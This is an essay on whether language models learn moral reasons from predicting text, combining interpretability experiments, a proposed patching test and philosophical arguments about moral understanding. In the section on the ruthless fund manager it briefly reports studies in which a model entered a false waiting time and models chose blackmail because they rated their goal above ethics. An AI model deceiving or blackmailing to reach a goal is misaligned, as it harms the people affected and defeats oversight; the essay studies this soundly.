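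The models can nonetheless distinguish moral questions from other kinds. When prompted to complete "is a matter of" after a phrase, in 81% to 92% of cases they gave the highest probability to the standard that human raters had chosen, compared with 20% for guessing. They could also distinguish driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, a moral matter, from driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly imprudent. But this distinction has only a small effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight small models tested, removing or exchanging the direction that encodes it weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

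### A shortcut or a sense of reasons

The shared mechanism is what we would expect if models judged acts by how unpleasant they sound. "Mocking", "forgetting" and "losing" all sound unpleasant, and a model that only tallied pleasant and unpleasant words could use the same heads for all three. In Ana's case, it would count "injured" and "broke her promise" without accounting for how one bears on the other. The raffle result fits this reading particularly well.

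But general sensitivity to reasons might look the same. There are reasons to inspect a tent or check a statistic, and a system that can recognise what counts for and against an act has no obvious need for separate machinery for moral cases. The raffle result fits this reading too. The stranger's injury is bad luck, and Ana has a reason to stop because the injury is bad for him, so a system could hardly recognise that reason without being able to recognise bad luck.

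Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Liga and colleagues contrast Elliot Turiel, who treated moral judgment as a domain of its own, with Haidt and others, who treat it as one use of a general capacity for evaluation. Liga and colleagues take no side, and their results don't depend on which view is right. Even finding a separate moral mechanism wouldn't have settled whether language models learn the reasons behind moral verdicts, since the mechanism might have been only a list of forbidden acts.

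The heads may also only relay a judgment computed by other components. Liga and colleagues found that the heads draw on the words that differ between the two versions of a pair, and affect the answer mostly through later components. The heads may also matter less when a model chooses than when it judges. When the models had to pick one of two options instead of completing a sentence, disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models.

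Distinguishing the two readings requires cases where the facts are unpleasant but the act may not be wrong. One example is stealing medicine for a dying child. Theft and death both sound bad, but the theft may be justified. To judge it, a model has to let one consideration outweigh another.

### One fact outweighing another

In Ross's account, Ana's promise still counts after the injury outweighs it, which is why she owes Ben an apology. If Ben had cancelled the lunch, the promise would no longer count. She should help the man in both cases, so the verdict alone can't show whether a model distinguishes an outweighed reason from one that no longer applies.

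None of the experiments above measures whether a model represents one fact as outweighing another or taking away its force. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) comes closest. It represents a conflict between two values as the difference between two internal measurements, one for each value. In five models, this helped to predict how other pairs of values would conflict. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, adding the corresponding directions shifted how the model judged trade-offs. This is evidence that models represent priorities between values, but a fixed ranking of values could produce much the same results. For Ross, the stronger duty depends on the circumstances, so a broken wrist might justify breaking Ana's promise when a scratched thumb would not.

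Models may not handle exceptions well. "Promises should be kept", like "birds fly", is generally true but has exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several leading models did well on simple inferences from such generalisations, but that most either treated the generalisations as having no exceptions or did not distinguish conclusions that new information can overturn from conclusions that are certain. The study tested models' answers, not their internal states, and newer models may do better.

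### A patching test for Ana's promise

A test could start with four versions of Ana's story that break off before she decides what to do.

| The man has | Ben is waiting for | Ana has more reason to |
|---|---|---|
| A broken wrist | Lunch | Help the man |
| A broken wrist | His insulin | Go to Ben |
| A scratched thumb | Lunch | Go to Ben |
| A broken wrist | Nothing, as he has cancelled | Help the man |

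Each story then continues in one of two ways, with Ana driving the man to hospital or driving on to Ben, and ends with "What Ana did was morally". The model's preference for helping is its score for helping minus its score for driving on.

Researchers would first train a probe on many other stories to find a direction that separates cases where the stranger has the stronger claim from cases where the friend does. They would then run the model on the version with the broken wrist and the lunch. At the last token before Ana acts, they would replace the hidden state's value along that direction with the value from another version, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at that token cannot depend on what Ana does next.

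The table shows what should happen to the model's preference for helping, depending on what the copied number represents.

| What the number represents | Copied from the insulin version | Copied from the scratched-thumb version |
|---|---|---|
| How much Ben needs Ana | Falls | No change |
| How much the man needs her | No change | Falls |
| How grim the story sounds | No change | No change |
| Whose claim is stronger | Falls | Falls |

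The grimness of the story should affect the scores for both acts about equally, so it makes no difference. The insulin version changes only Ben's need, and the scratched-thumb version changes only the man's need. A single number that shifts in the right direction with each change, and changes the verdict accordingly, would be good evidence that the model compares the two claims.

The number might still be a running total of word cues, with "insulin" counting for Ben and "wrist" for the stranger. Another version of the story could mention that Ben has already taken his insulin. The word still appears, but Ben no longer needs Ana to bring him any, so copying the number from this version should have little effect. The test would also need many stories with other facts, such as one about a teacher who finds a lost child on the way to a colleague's farewell party.

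The version with the cancelled lunch tests whether an outweighed promise still counts. The researchers would have Ana drive the man to hospital, end the story with "Ana owes Ben an", and measure the probability the model gives to "apology". It should be high if Ben was waiting and low if he had cancelled. They could then copy the number from the original into the insulin version, so that the model favours helping the man. If the probability of "apology" also fell sharply, the model would be treating an outweighed promise as if Ana had never made it.

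Existing work suggests some controls. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copies a hidden state from a prompt that spells out a constraint and checks that this changes the model's decision where the constraint applies, but not where it has been removed. Likewise, copying the number should have little effect in a story where Ana meets nobody on the road. Researchers should also repeat the test with random directions, which Reblitz-Richardson did not do.

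A negative result would be hard to interpret because later layers could attend back to the word "insulin" and undo the change, or the weighing might happen at other tokens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches both the question "Is the author in the wrong?" and filler such as line breaks, and a thorough version of Ana's test would also try several positions.

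A positive result in a base model would show that next-token prediction can teach a model to weigh one reason against another. To find out whether predicting reasons makes this more likely, researchers could run the same test on a model trained on the original moral text and another trained on a shuffled copy, and see whether the number has a larger effect in the first.

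## What predicting reasons would show about moral understanding

If a base model passes this test and does weigh the stranger's need against Ben's, whether it understands why Ana did the right thing depends on what moral understanding is. On one influential account, moral understanding consists of abilities that a model could largely acquire by predicting text. Critics of that account think it also depends on seeing how a reason bears on one's own conduct, or on personal experience.

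### Six abilities

If Ben's sister tells him that Ana was right because the man could have died, and Ben believes her, he knows why Ana was right. He may not yet understand why. The philosopher Alison Hills draws this distinction in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). On her account, Ben understands why Ana was right if he can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why she was right
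- explain it in his own words
- conclude from the danger to the man that she was right
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case
- give the right explanation when he hears only the verdict
- give the right explanation in a similar case.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Hills calls this combination cognitive control. Each ability comes in degrees, so moral understanding does too.

Next-token training exercises most of these abilities. Following explanations helps a model predict disputes, and extending them to similar cases helps it predict answers to "what if" questions. The model practices finding the reason when a comment opens with a verdict, and drawing the verdict when a judge gives reasons first. Keyword rules may account for part of the model's success in each case, but the ability always helps somewhat.

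A model with low loss less obviously meets the requirement to explain in one's own words, because it produces the author's words, whoever the author is. But this requirement is presumably meant to exclude people who can only repeat what they heard, and a model that can restate an explanation in many new ways is doing more than repeating.

A more serious gap is that understanding requires giving the *right* explanation. Nobody can understand why Ana was wrong to stop if she wasn't wrong. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the explanation the writer gives, which is the right one only when the writer reasons well.

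### The ruthless fund manager

Even a person who always gives the right explanation may be missing something. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need, then raise the price. The manager accepts that this would be wrong, and he can explain why. It would be wrong because he could not justify it to the patients, who could reasonably reject any principle that let him profit by harming their health. But he sees no reason to justify himself to them. He concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and he raises the price.

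The manager can explain why the price rise is wrong, but Dishaw argues that he still lacks moral understanding because he doesn't see that the wrongness of an act is a reason not to do it.

One might object that the ruthless manager understands well enough and just doesn't care. Dishaw answers with the example of a weak-willed manager, whose failing is one of motivation because he concludes that he should not raise the price but can't resist the profit. The ruthless manager never reaches that conclusion, so he is mistaken about what to do as well as badly motivated.

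Another objection is that someone who doesn't see why wrongness counts against an act doesn't know what wrongness is, and so can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw replies that we can understand why something is so without fully understanding what it is. If Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, Alice can understand her choice without knowing that ophthalmologists are doctors, because that fact plays no part in the explanation. Similarly, the fact that we should avoid wrong acts plays no part in explaining why the price rise is wrong.

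This reply is not entirely convincing. Being a doctor is incidental to Zoe's choice, but counting against an act may be most of what "wrong" means. If it is, the ruthless manager may use the word only to report what other people condemn. He would then not understand why the price rise is wrong, however fluently he explained it, and fluent explanation would be even weaker evidence of moral understanding than Dishaw supposes.

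Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, draws a related distinction between analytical and behavioural competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which acts they support. Behavioural competence is the disposition to do those acts. A person can have either without the other, because some people know what is right but are disinclined to do it, while others analyse reasons badly but reliably do the right thing. On this distinction, the weak-willed manager has only analytical competence. The ruthless manager has neither, because he is wrong about which act his reasons support.

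So to avoid the ruthless manager's mistake, a model would need to conclude "I should not do it" from "this would be wrong", but it would not need desires. Training text contains many people who draw this conclusion and many who don't, and a model has to predict both. Given the first half of the ruthless manager's monologue, the model with the lowest loss will continue it with the price rise.

Researchers have to make a model choose to find out whether it takes the step itself. In Dana's place, Reblitz-Richardson's small model often entered the false waiting time against its own judgment, and it could resemble either manager. A researcher could find out which one by asking it, in Dana's place, what it should do all things considered before letting it choose. The models that called blackmail ethically doubtful but rated their goal as more important look more like the ruthless manager.

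Dishaw also describes people who understand a good deal without being able to explain the right verdict. A journalist about to travel to a war zone wonders whether to tell her parents. She sees that having to lie to them counts against keeping it secret, and that the sleepless nights they would have count against telling them. She decides to lie, which we are to suppose is wrong. She can't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is, but she clearly understands much of her situation.

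Dishaw concludes from such cases that an important part of moral understanding is grasping how a consideration bears on what to do. This grasp requires being aware of the consideration, treating it as important, and being disposed to use it well in deciding, but it doesn't require a theory. Someone who wakes on Sunday and remembers promising to help a friend move will stop thinking about jogging and start looking for suitable clothes, even if he has no idea why promises create obligations.

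A model can have a good grasp of the moral considerations and still give a wrong verdict or a poor explanation, so neither failure on a test shows that it lacks that grasp. The ambulance stories come closer to measuring what Dishaw describes, because they test whether a consideration shifts the model's verdict in the right direction.

### The anthropologist

An anthropologist might spend years in a village whose people refuse to eat with anyone who has touched a corpse. She might learn which reasons they accept and how they would apply them to a new case, such as a surgeon who wore gloves, until she can predict their verdicts and justifications as well as any villager. But she would not use those reasons to decide whom she should eat with, because she accepts none of them.

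A base model might relate to everybody's moral views in the same way. It could have a version of each ability on Hills's list, applied to what people with those views would say. There is some evidence of this flexibility. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of models, cites a 2023 study by Simmons in which models fitted their moral justifications to whichever political identity the prompt suggested.

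The anthropologist also has moral views of her own, and it isn't clear that a base model does. Lazar reports a test in which models choose between two statements. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as the researchers strengthen whatever makes it preferable. One base model scored 10% for coherence, while the best models scored 70% to 80%. The low score fits a model that predicts many kinds of author and has no settled preferences, but it may partly reflect how badly base models follow instructions.

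Post-training may not make a model act on moral reasons rather than just predict them. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that a model trained on people's rankings of its answers tracks human judgments, not the features that make an answer morally better. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, the model would give them. Semler compares the model to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

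We also need some idea of what accepting a reason would involve. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes a standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, on which giving a reason means taking on commitments. If those commitments conflict, the speaker must revise or withdraw something. Muhammad examined a short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then stipulated a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revision, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. One answer is very little evidence about models in general, but the standard explains what the anthropologist is missing. She has not committed herself to the villagers' reasons, so if she finds a contradiction in them, she can record it without having to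 withdraw anything.

The anthropologist objection is most troubling when a community's reasons are terrible. Before the American Civil War, many Southern writers defended slavery by arguing that the Bible permitted it and that the economy depended on it. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), George Fitzhugh claimed that slaves lived better than free workers in the North. To predict Fitzhugh's next sentence, a model has to learn how he gets from his premises to his conclusions. Predicting an absurd step correctly lowers the model's loss just as much as predicting a sound one.

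Suppose a Southern newspaper printed 100 letters about an owner who sold a child away from her mother. Ninety defended his property rights, and ten condemned him for what he did to the child. A model that gives a defence a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits on the verdict, compared with 3.00 bits for a model that gives it a probability of 0.1. Training on these letters would teach a model to predict the defence, whatever else it could infer about the sale.

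Modern text contains far more condemnation of slavery than defence of it, so most models will condemn it if asked. But next-token training on the letters would have produced a defence of slavery in the same way. Lazar believes that models clearly acquire some deep moral understanding from predicting internet text, and asks why they learn good moral reasoning when the text contains so much bad reasoning. They may learn both kinds, with post-training favouring the good, or good reasoning may help a model predict even the people who reason badly.

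### Do good objections win?

If people concede to good objections more often than to bad ones, a model that can tell good objections from bad will better predict how disputes unfold. It would then be able to judge the arguments in its training text, even though training only rewarded it for predicting them. This is the best reply to the anthropologist objection.

In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, declined to argue that a slave was a human being, because slaveholders had already admitted it in their own laws. Virginia, he said, punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of these if a white man did. A state that punishes people for crimes treats them as responsible for what they do, so it cannot consistently regard them as livestock. A model that could identify why this objection works might find the same kind of contradiction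 in an argument nobody had yet answered.

How much this skill improves prediction depends on how people respond to objections. Suppose half of all objections are sound. If writers concede to 60% of the sound objections and 10% of the unsound ones, telling them apart reduces a model's uncertainty about whether the writer will concede by 0.21 bits per reply. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the reduction is only 0.01 bits. Whether the objector was polite, or how many other people agreed, might then be more useful for prediction.

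There is little evidence on whether sound arguments win. The studies of students and meat did not compare good arguments with bad ones, and the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded for winning arguments did not become a better judge. Slavery in the United States ended after a war, not because its defenders had conceded the argument. A model trained only on the defenders' replies would have learned that objections like Douglass's usually fail.

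But a good objection can also affect what people say when they don't concede. They will often answer it if they can, and otherwise may change the subject, insult the critic or repeat themselves. Working out whether an unmoved slaveholder has an answer may therefore still help a model predict what he will say next. This makes the reply stronger than it would seem from the rate of concessions alone, though people also refuse to answer objections they find silly.

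Researchers could test whether base models distinguish an objection's soundness from its popularity. They would write pairs of objections matched in tone and length, one exposing a real contradiction in what somebody said and the other only an apparent one. They would then add these to discussions on a forum whose regulars always side with the storyteller. If a model predicted more evasion after the real contradictions, even though it predicted that the regulars would side with the storyteller either way, it would be responding to something about the arguments themselves.

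Success would still leave a large part of moral judgment untested. Spotting contradictions helps only if some of the premises we keep are true. A slaveholder could answer Douglass by abolishing the criminal laws and keeping the slaves, which would make his position more consistent but no less terrible.

A model that can judge arguments also may not use that ability. Semler compares models with children, who may first learn morality from praise and scolding but later reflect critically on moral principles. Semler doubts that pattern recognition and training on human rankings can produce the same capacity. This may be right, but it doesn't follow from what the training rewards. A pupil who learns algebra to please her teacher may eventually catch the teacher's mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can do something similar with moral arguments.

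### Moral truth and moral talk

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, a model that has mastered what people say about morality has at most some evidence about what is right, and the value of that evidence depends on how reliable people's moral judgments are.

Suppose a model predicts a community's considered verdicts with 90% accuracy, and 80% of those verdicts are true. If there are only two possible verdicts and the model's errors are unrelated to the community's, the share of its predictions that are true is

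0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model could do better than the average person if people make different mistakes, because combining many verdicts tends to cancel those mistakes out. Combining verdicts can't cancel a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as the one in the newspaper letters. Nobody can measure the 80% without an agreed rule book.

Others think that people create morality by arguing and living together. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) defend a view of this kind in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*. On their theory, a concept consists of relations between things that stand for one another, so the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. A child learns it from how people around her talk about effort and reward, and contributes to it whenever she complains that something is unfair. On this view, values are social objects with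 a history, and understanding a value means understanding the different people and conflicts that shaped it.

They argue that a language model acquires concepts in a comparable way. Training adjusts its internal associations to fit the text, and people and other models may later learn from its output. They regard all the text ever written as a very good model of a society's shared meanings, and a language model as an approximation of that text. They also argue that language has special authority on values, because people have done horrible things in the name of good, and our stated ideals are a better guide than our conduct. They conclude that a model without post-training already grasps morality "in concept".

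If this is right, a model that learns to predict moral discourse learns what morality consists of, or at least the part that people wrote down, and not just what some people believe. Pock and colleagues admit that the written record is incomplete, because cultures with strong oral traditions leave few texts. They also admit that society is unjust and that a model of it will be unjust too.

However, what Pock and colleagues call grasping morality in concept is very close to the anthropologist's understanding. They distinguish morality as a system of values from morality as a field of discourse about such systems, and accept that models may not grasp morality's content. Their examples include American wartime talk of the Japanese as the enemy. A model that grasps this field of discourse can represent Fitzhugh's place in it as well as Douglass's, but it needs something more to see that Douglass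 was right. Pock and colleagues accept that people who train models must argue about which values to favour, and the concept alone can't settle that argument.

A different version of the social view could settle the question. The ruthless manager's own explanation relies on the idea that an act is wrong if those it affects could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. If that is what wrongness is, moral truth depends on where well-conducted reasoning would lead, not on what a community currently believes. A model that could tell which objections succeed and follow them further than the participants had would then be doing moral inquiry. Its skill would be much closer to moral understanding than it would be on the realist's view. Skill at predicting who would be persuaded would still show little of that understanding.

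On the social view, mastery is easiest to achieve if whatever a community accepts is right for that community. An accurate predictor of the newspaper letters would then know that selling the child was permissible there. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the view.

Sentimentalist philosophers think moral judgment depends on feeling. On some versions of this view, a system with no feelings could predict every moral judgment without making any itself. Lazar wonders whether a morally competent model without feelings would refute sentimentalism, or whether finding that models' moral judgments rely on circuits that work like emotions would support it. Either way, a sentimentalist can't infer moral understanding from prediction alone.

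In their own tests, Lazar and his collaborators try to avoid these disputes by asking whether an answer is reasonable rather than true. They count an answer as reasonable if it is well argued and within a socially acceptable range. This is a sensible way to evaluate a chatbot that serves people with different moral views, but it doesn't fully avoid the problem of slavery, because defending slavery was socially acceptable in Fitzhugh's Virginia.

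### Reasons learned from others

Everything a base model learns about morality comes from what people wrote. Philosophers often find it odd to rely on other people for moral views. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Robert Hopkins thinks we can gain moral knowledge by taking someone's word, but that this knowledge isn't good enough. Hills thinks a virtuous person should be her own moral compass, not merely have access to one.

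But learning from an argument is different from taking someone's word. A student who reads Rachels on vegetarianism and then works out what his argument implies about leather shoes is thinking for herself, even though she got the argument from him. A model that handled fifty new versions of Ana's case would also be doing more than repeating what it had read. So getting its reasons from other people does not by itself prevent a model from understanding them. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* argues that grasping explanations is not enough to make someone her own moral compass, but this would apply to the student as much as to the model.

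Personal experience may be more important. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Sliwa thinks Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Ben, who sat in the restaurant for two hours, may understand something about broken promises that he could not have learned from an argument.

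A base model has never waited for anyone and has only descriptions of waiting, though far more of them than anybody could read. Some of what Ben learned is information that people can write down, such as how soon he stopped worrying about Ana and began to feel foolish. He may also have gained a sense of how much a broken promise can matter, which text conveys less directly, for instance when somebody says they would rather have lost the money than the friend.

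A person who learns about a wrong only through argument also lacks some of this. The student may never have seen a factory farm, but she has felt pain and fear, so she can compare Rachels's description of an animal's suffering with her own experience. She will also see how people react when she acts on her views, and may change her mind when she sees that she has hurt someone. During next-token training, a model's only feedback is how well it predicted the text.

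If experience is part of moral understanding, no amount of text will be enough for a model to have it, but if experience is only the usual way of getting that understanding, a model might get it by reading. Sliwa writes of the importance of experience for "achieving" moral understanding, which suggests the second view. In that case, we should expect models to do worst on wrongs that people find hard to describe, or that the victims seldom had a chance to write about. For example, enslaved people, whom many states prohibited from learning to read, left far fewer accounts of slavery than their owners did.
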